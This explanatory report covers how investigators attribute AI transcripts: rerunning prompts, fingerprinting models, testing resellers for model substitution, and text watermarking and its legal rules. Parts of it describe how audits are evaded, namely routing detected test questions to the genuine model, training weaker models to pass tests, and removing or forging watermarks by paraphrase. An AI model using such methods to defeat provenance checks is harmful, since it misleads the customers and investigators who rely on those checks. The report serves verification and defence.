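The simplest way to check a transcript is to ask the same model the same question. When faked AI Overviews spread in 2024, Google advised people to repeat the search. The test is quick, but its result is easy to misread. The model may not repeat a genuine answer, either because it rarely gives that answer or because something has changed that the tester can't see. It may also produce the answer in a forged transcript, because the forger imitated something the model really does.

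### How many tries it takes

Since a model draws its words at random, the same sentences will almost never return. An investigator has to look for the same behaviour instead, such as a threat or an invented crime, and should decide beforehand what would count. If each try has the same probability p of showing the behaviour, the chance of missing it in n tries is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a model insults the user in one of every 1,000 answers to a certain question, on average. Someone who asks the question five times has a 99.5% chance of never seeing the insult. Someone who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 tries.

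| How often the model does it | Chance that 100 tries all miss it | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | about 3 million |

Repeated failures to reproduce an output still put an upper limit on how often it occurs. If 300 tries produce no insult, the model probably insults people in fewer than 1% of its answers under those conditions. That would refute a caption such as "it does this every time", but it wouldn't show that the screenshot is fake.

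Few people will read 3,000 answers, so an investigator would probably use another model to search them. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, it will produce about 30 false alarms for every three real insults, and a person will have to read everything it flags.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assign each query its own probability of producing a given behaviour. An investigator who paraphrases the question in a screenshot may therefore measure a different probability from that of the original question. The researchers used the highest probabilities seen in a small test to forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many queries. They also warn that a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

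### Why a genuine answer may not come back

The arithmetic holds only if every try takes place under the original conditions. A person working from a screenshot usually can't recreate them, because the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's standing instructions may be missing.

Earlier turns can greatly change a model's answer even when they are unrelated to the question. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked models for random numbers, both in new chats and partway through long ones. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B picked the digit 3 in 94% of new chats, but after a long conversation it picked 7 77% of the time. Suppose somebody posts the end of a long chat in which Gemma chose 7. A sceptic who checks this in a new chat will nearly always get a different digit, and may wrongly conclude that the post is fake.

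The model may also have changed since the transcript appeared. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for changes that providers had not announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider offers one model. They requested one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers compared averages over consecutive 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far larger than the endpoint's usual variation.

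They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints run by seven providers, a little under one change per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers the researchers contacted, declined to give details.

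The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but the models in the ChatGPT app change much more often. A person who wants to repeat a ChatGPT conversation can use the app, which supplies OpenAI's current instructions but may run a newer model, or a dated version in the API, which is more likely to be the old model but lacks the app's instructions.

Routing makes rare behaviour even harder to find. If a model insults people once in 1,000 answers, and a product sends it only one in ten questions of a certain kind, a user asking such questions will see an insult once in 10,000 answers on average. A 95% chance of seeing one would take about 30,000 tries.

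Publicity can also make a screenshot impossible to reproduce, because the company may respond by blocking the question, retraining the model or changing the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues recount three occasions in 2025 when users of X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. Two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Once a company reverses such a change, anyone who repeats the question is testing the model under different instructions.

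The company that made a model eventually retires it. Anyone can keep running an open-weight model after that, but only the company can run a closed one.

### What a successful repetition shows

If running the model again reproduces the behaviour, the model can produce such text under the conditions of the test. That makes the original post more believable, but it doesn't show that the model wrote it. A forger who knows that a chatbot tends to flatter its users can write a flattering reply by hand, and other people who ask the chatbot the same question will get flattering replies too.

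For many purposes, the origin of the original transcript doesn't matter. If a thousand new chats with no hidden instructions produce 50 threats, the model has a problem even if the first screenshot was fake. The new transcripts are also better evidence, because the investigator knows the full input and how many of the answers were harmless. The origin matters more when the claim is about one event, such as whether a chatbot gave a particular person dangerous advice on a particular day.

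### Choosing questions that separate models

Repeating a question tests for a behaviour. To identify the model itself, an investigator can use active fingerprinting. The best-known tool for this is LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), designed for security testers who want to know which model an application uses.

1. The researchers wrote or generated about 50 questions. A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever its system prompt.
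2. A search program picked the eight questions that worked best together. The types they drew on include requests for bomb-making instructions, because each model has its own way of refusing, and questions such as "Is climate change real?", which models tend to answer in a settled way. Others ask about the model's training data or mix several languages.
3. The investigator sends the eight questions to the service.
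4. An embedding model processes each question and answer, and a small neural network combines the eight results.
5. In the closed-set version, the network then names one of 42 known models. In the open-set version, it produces a signature, and the software looks for the most similar signature in a database.

Asking for the model's name can help here even when the answer is false. The small version of Microsoft's Phi-3 wrongly answered "GPT-4" and the medium version answered "Phi", which helps to tell the two apart.

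To train the network, the researchers ran each model under 75 set-ups, varying the system prompt, the temperature and whether the model received retrieved documents. They tested the network on set-ups left out of training. The closed-set version identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three. It did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with another company's fine-tuned version of that model.

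The open-set version was right 91% of the time. When the researchers left a model out of training and only added its signature to the database afterwards, accuracy fell to 81%, which is the more realistic figure for a tool that has to identify newly released models. Most of the 42 models are now obsolete, so LLMmap's 2024 results show that the approach works but not how well it separates today's models.

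### Comparing many answers at once

Sometimes the investigator already has a claim to test, such as a provider's statement that it serves Llama 3 8B. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two batches of data come from the same source. Unlike Anubis, this test doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it also works on services that return only text.

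1. The investigator chooses some prompts, for instance 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each from the service. A trusted copy of the model supplies another batch of the same size.
2. Software compares continuations of the same prompt in pairs. The score for a pair is the number of positions at which both texts have the same character.
3. It averages the scores for three kinds of pair and calculates a distance:

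distance = (average within the trusted batch) + (average within the service's batch) − 2 × (average between the batches)

4. To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, it repeats the calculation many times on pairs of batches that both come from the trusted copy. If the service's distance is larger than at least 95% of those, the investigator concludes that the service is different.

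In an invented example, two texts match at an average of 12 positions if both come from the trusted copy, 14 if both come from the service, and 9 if one comes from each. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the service ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, this test usually detected small alterations such as watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The median detection rate was 77.4% with ten continuations per prompt. The test almost always detected when a provider had swapped in a completely different model, but it missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

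The researchers then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of that company.

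A failed test doesn't identify the model or prove that the provider cheated. The provider may have compressed the right model or set it up incorrectly. For a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's, the trusted copy has to be the company's own API. The test can then show that a reseller's service differs from OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI is serving the model it names. It can also compare OpenAI's current answers with earlier ones, if somebody saved enough of them.

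### Questions that fit the service

Fixed questions work less well when the service has a narrow job. A shopping assistant may refuse to discuss climate change, and its long system prompt can change how it answers everything else. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore generates a question that suits the service and builds the rest of the test on the service's answer.

1. A helper model writes a question on the service's own subject, such as a product comparison with several fixed constraints. A request for a poem would get a different answer every time, while a plain factual question would get the same answer from every model.
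2. The investigator puts the question to the service and to every candidate model, and compares the answers.
3. Software cuts the service's answer at three points and asks each candidate to continue from there. It compares these continuations with what the service actually wrote and keeps each candidate's two best scores. The right model should continue its own text most faithfully.
4. The service and the candidates all receive the first question and the service's answer, followed by a new question. The software compares their replies.
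5. It adds up the scores, which give equal weight to meaning and to shared sequences of words, and names the candidate with the highest total.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models, each under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. With three starting questions, it named the right model 80.6% of the time and had it among its first five choices 92.1% of the time. With one starting question, its accuracy was between 56% and 66%. Identifying one service cost about four cents.

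In the same test, LLMmap scored 36.6% and Model Equality Testing 7.5%. Neither score is quite a fair measure of the older method. Both methods had to use reference answers collected under one general system prompt, whereas Pasquini and colleagues had trained LLMmap on many system prompts. When the researchers added references from other system prompts and cut the list of candidates to 12, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint to 87%. Model Equality Testing was designed to check one claim, not to choose among 27 models, and it often gave several candidates the same score.

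AdaptPrint can also leave the model unnamed when its top two candidates score almost equally. It assumes that one model answers throughout the test, so its results can be unreliable for a product that routes questions to several models.

### Long conversations

These tests normally use new chats as their reference. Tian found that when a conversation gets long, this makes them wrongly flag services that run the genuine model. Midway through long conversations, Model Equality Testing rejected each of the study's nine models at least 55% of the time, although all were genuine. LLMmap also wrongly flagged genuine models in at least 35% of cases, partly because their answers to its questions began to refer to the conversation.

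The opposite mistake happens when a service changes models partway through. Tian simulated a reseller that uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the first four turns and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the rest. A style classifier spotted 97% of DeepSeek's replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. When the replacement was Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the figure fell from 87% to 54%. The new model was imitating the style of the earlier replies. Switching after the fourth of eight turns would save the reseller 52% to 61% of its costs, because users' software resends the whole conversation with every message, which makes the later turns the most expensive.

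Tian's solution, called LINEUP, is a stricter form of repeating the question. The investigator sends the entire conversation so far to the company's official API four times. A classifier then ranks the service's reply among the four API replies by how closely each resembles the claimed model's writing. An honest service's reply will rank last about one time in five by chance, so the test combines the rankings from four turns. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models, LINEUP caught 81% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest conversations. Checking four turns against Sonnet cost about 45 cents.

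LINEUP requires the same conversation history and settings, and the official replies must be collected at nearly the same time as the replies being tested. In an early run, they were collected two to four days later, and the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet conversations, when about one would be normal. Those numbers are too small to show how quickly the comparison becomes unreliable. Even so, Tian recommends collecting both sets of replies within the same minute, which is impossible for a screenshot from last month.

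### What customers of resellers received

A programmer who uses an API sends a model's name and gets text back. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) puts it, "Nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer". The risk of getting a different model is greatest with unofficial resellers, which are popular where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google don't sell access or where their prices are too high.

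Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers named in the code of 187 research papers. They studied three more closely because these were popular, were open to the public and offered the models they wanted to test. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each of the three, or 24 endpoints in all.

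With LLMmap, updated to include newer models, 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model, but only loosely. Every reseller had at least two failures, and the worst had five out of eight. The figures cover only three resellers, so they don't give a failure rate for all 17.

Some mismatches look like attempts to save money. One reseller's GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and two resellers' DeepSeek-Reasoner matched the non-reasoning DeepSeek-Chat. Others are harder to explain. In four of the 11 cases, LLMmap identified a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Two resellers' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet their scores on a difficult math test were only two to eight percentage points below those of the real GPT-5.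 A model that small should have done much worse, so LLMmap may have correctly detected a change but misidentified the model.

The researchers tested their methods on six endpoints they had set up, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap reached the right verdict 96% of the time and wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time. Model Equality Testing was right 88% of the time and missed 19% of the substitutions. At these error rates, false alarms alone could hardly account for 11 failures out of 24. The researchers still caution that a match with another model supports but does not prove a claim about identity.

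Passing the test didn't guarantee normal behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or turned off the model's thinking to save money. If so, a customer who complained about Gemini's medical advice would have named the right model but described a version that Google's own customers don't get.

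A person can therefore honestly misname a model. For example, a student might buy access to "GPT-5" from a reseller that supplies a different model, receive an absurd answer and post it under the name GPT-5. Checking the poster's honesty wouldn't uncover this mistake, so an investigator should also ask which company's service the poster used.

A reseller can also prepare for an audit. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds while flagging 1% of ordinary requests, so a reseller could send the test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that providers can also train a weaker model to pass such tests.

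### When the service is no longer there

All of these methods query a live service, so they can't identify which model produced a text once the service has closed or the company has retired the model. Four of the 17 resellers had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, so nobody can now test whether those four served the models they sold.

Saved answers can sometimes be used when the original model is no longer available. Model Equality Testing needs only two batches of text, so a researcher who collected thousands of answers from a model before its retirement could still compare them with a second large batch. A single viral reply is far too little text for this test. Two of AdaptPrint's comparisons could in principle use an old transcript, since putting the question to the candidate models and asking them to continue the answer doesn't require the original service.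 But the candidates would still have to be available, and Li and colleagues tested the method only on live services. They also found that accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced their specially written question with one from a public collection of programming tasks, and the question in a viral post would be no better suited.

A rerun could tie a single text to a model if it also repeated the random draws. The software's random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checks that use a shared seed from methods such as Model Equality Testing, which show only that a set of answers fits a model's usual pattern. With the seed, the settings, the full input and the weights, an investigator could generate the text again and compare it token by token, allowing for occasional rounding differences. A screenshot contains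 only part of the input and does not include the seed, settings or weights.

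## Can a watermark show which model wrote a text?

A watermark compensates for the lack of a random seed by tying a model's random draws to a secret key and to the words already written. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text follows the resulting pattern, without knowing the prompt or running the model. Because the pattern is in the choice of words, it survives retyping and screenshots, unlike C2PA metadata.

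A detected watermark is good evidence of which company's model produced the wording. It identifies the exact version only if the company gives each version its own key, and the evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't.

### The green-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the watermark that is easiest to understand. The software does the following for every new token.

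1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, which determines the token's probability.
2. The software runs the previous token through a hash function and uses the result to start a random number generator. A company that wants to keep its mark private includes a secret key in the hash.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and a "red list". The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ.
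4. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. It then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Each token leads to a new split, so a word that is green in one place may be red in the next, and readers see nothing odd. A detector with the key can recreate every split from the finished text and count the green tokens. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

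where T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. A text written without the lists should contain about γT green tokens. The z-score measures how far the real count is above that, in standard deviations.

Suppose the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25) and 40% of the tokens in each of two texts are green.

| Tokens in the text | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
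| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 50 | 80 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 16 | 2.2 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark when z is above 4, which happens by chance in about three unmarked texts out of 100,000. The longer text is well above this threshold. The shorter one has the same proportion of green tokens but falls below it, which is the right result because about one unmarked text in 40 would have at least 16 green tokens by chance. At this watermark strength, a text needs about 134 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, to reach the threshold.

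Many viral replies are shorter than that. An investigator with a whole conversation can combine the model's replies, since five replies of 40 tokens carry about as much evidence as one of 200. The investigator has to remove the user's messages first, because they would dilute the signal.

A company can also make the mark stronger by increasing δ. In one example by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of 36 tokens were green and z was 7.4. But a larger δ pushes the model harder towards words it would not otherwise have chosen, which can make the writing worse.

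### Why predictable text carries little signal

A watermark has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next word. Suppose two words are equally likely, one green and one red, and δ is 2. The boost multiplies the green word's odds by about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, its probability only falls to about 99.3%, so the detector will almost certainly count a red token.

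Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The detector caught 98.4% of 200-token texts. When the researchers excluded the most predictable quarter of the texts, it caught all the others. The texts it missed typically contained passages that the model had memorised from human writing and reproduced almost word for word.

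The same limit applies to every mark that works through word choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Principia", which in a sentence about Newton has to be followed by "Mathematica". Anthropic adds that code generally carries less of its mark than other writing. A watermark is therefore much harder to detect in an agent's log, which may be mostly commands and code, than in an essay or a page of personal advice.

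Repetition causes the opposite error, making human-written text look watermarked. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 30 times will contain 30 green tokens because of one coincidence. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once.

### Tournament sampling

The green-list scheme raises the probability of some words above the probability the model gave them. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which can leave each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. It does this by holding a small knockout tournament for each token.

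In an invented example, a model might be continuing the phrase "The weather today was cold and". In a tournament with three rounds, the software first draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It then hashes the key together with the last few tokens (four in the paper's experiments) to give each word a score of 0 or 1 for each round.

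| Word | Copies among the eight candidates | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

1. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the word with the higher score in each pair goes through. Suppose the pairs are grey and overcast, grey and grey, overcast and windy, and grey and overcast. "Overcast" beats "grey" twice, one "grey" goes through because it met another "grey", and a coin toss settles the tie between "overcast" and "windy". If "overcast" wins the toss, three copies of it and one of "grey" remain.
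2. "Grey" now meets "overcast" and wins, because it has the higher score in this round. The other two copies of "overcast" meet, and one goes through.
3. "Overcast" beats "grey" in the final, so the model writes "overcast".

With another key, or after different words, "grey" might have won. The scores are as random as coin tosses, so neither word has an advantage across all keys. But for any one key, winning words tend to have high scores. The detector recalculates the score of every word in a text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. If all eight candidates are "Mathematica", the tournament has no effect and that word adds no evidence.

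Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The full set of candidates would then be more than a billion per token, but the software can compute the same result without drawing them. On one small Google model, watermarking increased the time per token by 0.57%.

They also tested SynthID-Text on users of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The service sent some requests to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and the researchers compared the ratings for about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both small enough to be chance. This is strong evidence that the mark doesn't make answers noticeably worse. The researchers measured detection separately, on smaller open-weight models answering general questions, so the Gemini test doesn't show how often a detector recognises Gemini's text.

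OpenAI's method, textGrain, also preserves each word's average probability across keys. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained the idea to *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half of the possible keys might raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Even with a fixed key, the word is still chosen at random, so the same question can get different answers.

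### What a detected mark identifies

The owner of a watermark key can conclude that a text probably contains words chosen by one of the owner's models. According to Anthropic, its key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. The key doesn't detect text from another company's model, even one that uses the same kind of watermark, and the watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

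A watermark can distinguish models that write too similarly to tell apart by style. Detectors that judge by style usually attribute Kimi K3's writing to Claude, but Moonshot doesn't have Anthropic's key, so Kimi K3's text shouldn't carry Claude's watermark. A possible exception is a model trained on Claude's watermarked text. Researchers showed in 2024 that a student model can learn to reproduce the watermark in its training text, although learning watermarks that distort the writing very little took a great deal of text. Nobody has published evidence that a commercial model has learned Claude's watermark this way.

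Anthropic would need more than one key to identify which Claude model wrote a text. It could give each model its own key and test a disputed text against all of them, but every extra test adds another chance of a false match. If each of 19 keys wrongly matched 1% of unmarked texts, about 17% of unmarked texts would match at least one. The company could compensate with a stricter threshold, but then it would miss more short watermarked texts.

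*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) found signs that several Claude models share their keys. A fixed key always favours the same candidates after the same preceding tokens, so models that share a key should lean towards the same words in the same places. In September 2026, how often Claude Fable 5.1 picked its favourite of four words varied by up to 57 percentage points, depending on the text just before. The variation was 12 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic then listed as unmarked.

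By November, Anthropic listed both models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov repeated the test. Sonnet 5's variation had risen to 47 points, in nearly the same pattern as Fable's (correlation 0.86). Two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also matched Fable's pattern. If the models do share keys, Claude's watermark can show that a text came from an Anthropic model, but not whether Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1 wrote it.

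The evidence isn't conclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some kinds more often than others, so its result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked Qwen model also showed 59 points of variation in a similar test, so a large variation doesn't prove that a model has a watermark. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no variation after Anthropic listed it as marked. The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence, because a watermark explains why the same model began to lean the same way as related models. Only Anthropic's detector could confirm that any of these responses carried a mark. Ten earlier versions of the test on Fable found nothing, which shows how hard it is for an outsider to establish even whether a company marks its text.

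A genuine mark can also mislead. Claude chooses every word of its translations, so if somebody uses it to translate a Japanese conversation with ChatGPT, the English text will carry Claude's mark even though ChatGPT gave the original answers. A user can also ask Claude to invent a conversation in which another company's chatbot threatens someone. Detecting Claude's mark would then help to expose the fake. But if the invented conversation is between a user and Claude, the mark will seem to confirm that it took place.

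### What a scheme can guarantee

A detector's answer means little without a standard for the right answer. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) propose a standard based on an imagined ledger, which records every prompt a company's model has received and every response it has given, and which nobody can alter or delete. A rule then determines which texts count as coming from those responses. The strictest version of the rule accepts only exact extracts, while a more tolerant one also accepts lightly edited text.

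A watermark then substitutes for looking the text up in the ledger. Song and Shahabi call a scheme faithful if nobody with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of finding a text on which the detector and the ledger disagree, even after querying both the model and the detector. The scheme isn't robust enough if the detector misses a text that the ledger contains, and it isn't sound if the detector reports a mark in a text that the ledger wouldn't attribute to the company.

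Most earlier work guaranteed soundness only for text written independently of the key, such as a novel from 1950. That guarantee covers an innocent author who has never used the model, but it doesn't hold against someone who has collected thousands of marked answers and uses them to make a forgery. Song and Shahabi consider the guarantee too narrow, since people now see AI-written text everywhere.

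They show that a faithful scheme exists for an artificial model that produces every possible text with equal probability. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to real language models, which are much more predictable. Their more demanding goal is a mark that nobody can forge, even after studying the detector's code and key. No existing scheme achieves this, although they think one may be possible.

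Even a watermark that perfectly replaced the ledger would identify only the provider under this framework, not the model version, unless the company kept a separate ledger for each version. The ledger also records everything the model wrote, including text a user requested, such as a villain's speech. A watermark can't show that the user requested it, though the company's real logs could.

### Removed and forged marks

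Editing a text can damage the watermark in more tokens than were changed, because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. In a scheme that uses the previous four tokens, changing one token can spoil its own score and the next four. Replacing a random 10% of the tokens leaves only about 59% with intact scores, and replacing 25% leaves about 24%.

OpenAI's results for textGrain show a similar decline. According to 樊, replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. Translation and paraphrase by another model change far more words. Search Engine Journal reports that a paraphrasing attack presented at a 2025 conference removed the watermarks of seven recent methods almost every time, for less than a dollar per million tokens. That attack wasn't tested on Claude's version of SynthID-Text.

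People who post a shocking transcript have more reason to forge a watermark than to remove one. Researchers have shown on test models that outsiders can sometimes learn enough from a model's watermarked answers to produce text that the model's detector identifies as watermarked. Dathathri and colleagues also list forgery among the known weaknesses of watermarks like theirs.

A watermark that survives small corrections also survives small edits that change the meaning. If a user deletes the word "not" from a long answer about mixing medicines, nearly all the scores stay the same and the detector still finds the mark. The finding would be correct, because Claude wrote almost every word, but it would make the altered advice seem to be Claude's. A digital signature would fail after the same edit, so it is better for proving the exact words, although a watermark is better for tracing text that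 people have copied and reformatted.

### Who marks text in late 2026

Companies were slow to adopt watermarks for text. OpenAI said in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* that it was prioritizing tools for images and audio. European law has since changed the position of the largest American labs.

| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can use the detector |
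| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Output of 19 listed Claude models, worldwide, including the API and most cloud services | Eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups, plus some business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text anywhere if the customer turns the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
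| Google | Responses in the Gemini chatbot, as of October 2024 | Early testers of a detection website announced in May 2025 |

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a programmer changes the temperature or two related settings. Desyatirikov didn't change them, so this exception doesn't explain why Haiku 4.5 seemed unmarked.

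OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, that watermarks would reach eligible European users over the following weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector's output shows only whether it found an OpenAI watermark and doesn't identify the user. A journalist with access could therefore connect a text to OpenAI but would need other evidence to identify the model version. OpenAI is withholding the detector from the general public because of the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms.

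Longer texts are much easier to detect, according to figures from OpenAI that Rijo reports. With the detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked texts, it missed roughly one in five marked psychology texts of 200 tokens, but only one in 20 at 400 tokens. It detected a substantially smaller share of marked mathematics texts. On 2 December, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* described a new watermark and detector that found 91% to 95% of marked texts of 256 tokens, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts. Mistral reports that this was better than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain, but it made the comparison itself, and OpenAI made a similar claim for textGrain two months earlier.

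Open-weight models are much harder to watermark. Most text watermarks are part of the software that draws the tokens, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can use different software. Researchers have also tried building a mark into the weights. In experiments on small models from 2022, such a mark was difficult to remove without ruining the text. But the developer would have to choose to add it, and couldn't add it to copies people have already downloaded. The many existing copies of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models will therefore keep producing unmarked text.

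### What a missing mark shows

An investigator who finds no watermark in a transcript has usually learned very little about whether it is genuine. An American's ordinary ChatGPT conversation has no watermark by default, and neither does a Claude conversation from early 2026, so the lack of one in either is not evidence for or against its being genuine. The same is true of a two-sentence reply, a block of code or a heavily edited text, even when the model does add a watermark.

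A missing mark can't show that a person wrote the text. The text may come from an open-weight model or from a company that doesn't mark its output, or somebody may have paraphrased a marked model's output. A negative result from Anthropic's detector also doesn't rule out OpenAI's models. To rule out several labs, an investigator would need access to each one's detector, and most people don't have access to any.

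A missing watermark is informative when a specific claim implies that the text should have one. Suppose someone posts 600 words of relationship advice and says that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them yesterday, word for word. Opus 5.5's text is watermarked, the passage is long, and advice can be worded in many ways. If Anthropic's detector found no watermark, the claim would be in doubt. It is hard to say how much, because neither of Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark gives a detection rate.

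### What the law requires

Laws on labelling AI-generated content mainly aim to tell people that a machine made something, not which machine it was.

| Law | In force since | Does it cover plain text? | What the label has to show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 | Yes | That AI generated or altered the content |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | That AI generated the content; the data attached to a file must also identify the provider |
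| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No, only images, video and audio | The provider, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The method must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, and systems already on the market before August 2026 have a transition period. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but Article 50 still applies to them, even though a user can switch the mark off.

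A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Anthropic, a signatory, says about 190 organisations have signed it. Search Engine Journal reports that the code asks signatories to test their marks against deliberate removal and copying, and to give people a way to check them. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the threshold for very short texts is 200 tokens, or about 150 words (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many replies that people share as screenshots are shorter than that.

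Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, points out that organisations that publish AI-generated content have separate duties. Under Article 50(4), they must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties don't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a chatbot's answer on a private account doesn't have to label it.

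China's measures rely more on visible labels. A chatbot service must put a notice in the text or on the screen around it. It must also add hidden data to any file it generates, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user who copies a paragraph out of the app can easily leave the notice and the hidden data behind. Users can also ask for text without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels.

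California's law comes closest to requiring attribution to an exact version. Providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, including the system's name and version number where feasible. They must also offer the public a free detection tool. The disclosure requirement does not cover text, so a large chatbot service does not have to record its version in the messages its model writes.

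## How much should a match raise confidence?

In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But only 41.5% of the 689 texts it attributed to Anthropic came from Anthropic. The 98% covers only texts from those three labs, whereas the accuracy of an Anthropic attribution also depends on who wrote the other texts in the collection and how often the detector wrongly attributes them to Anthropic.

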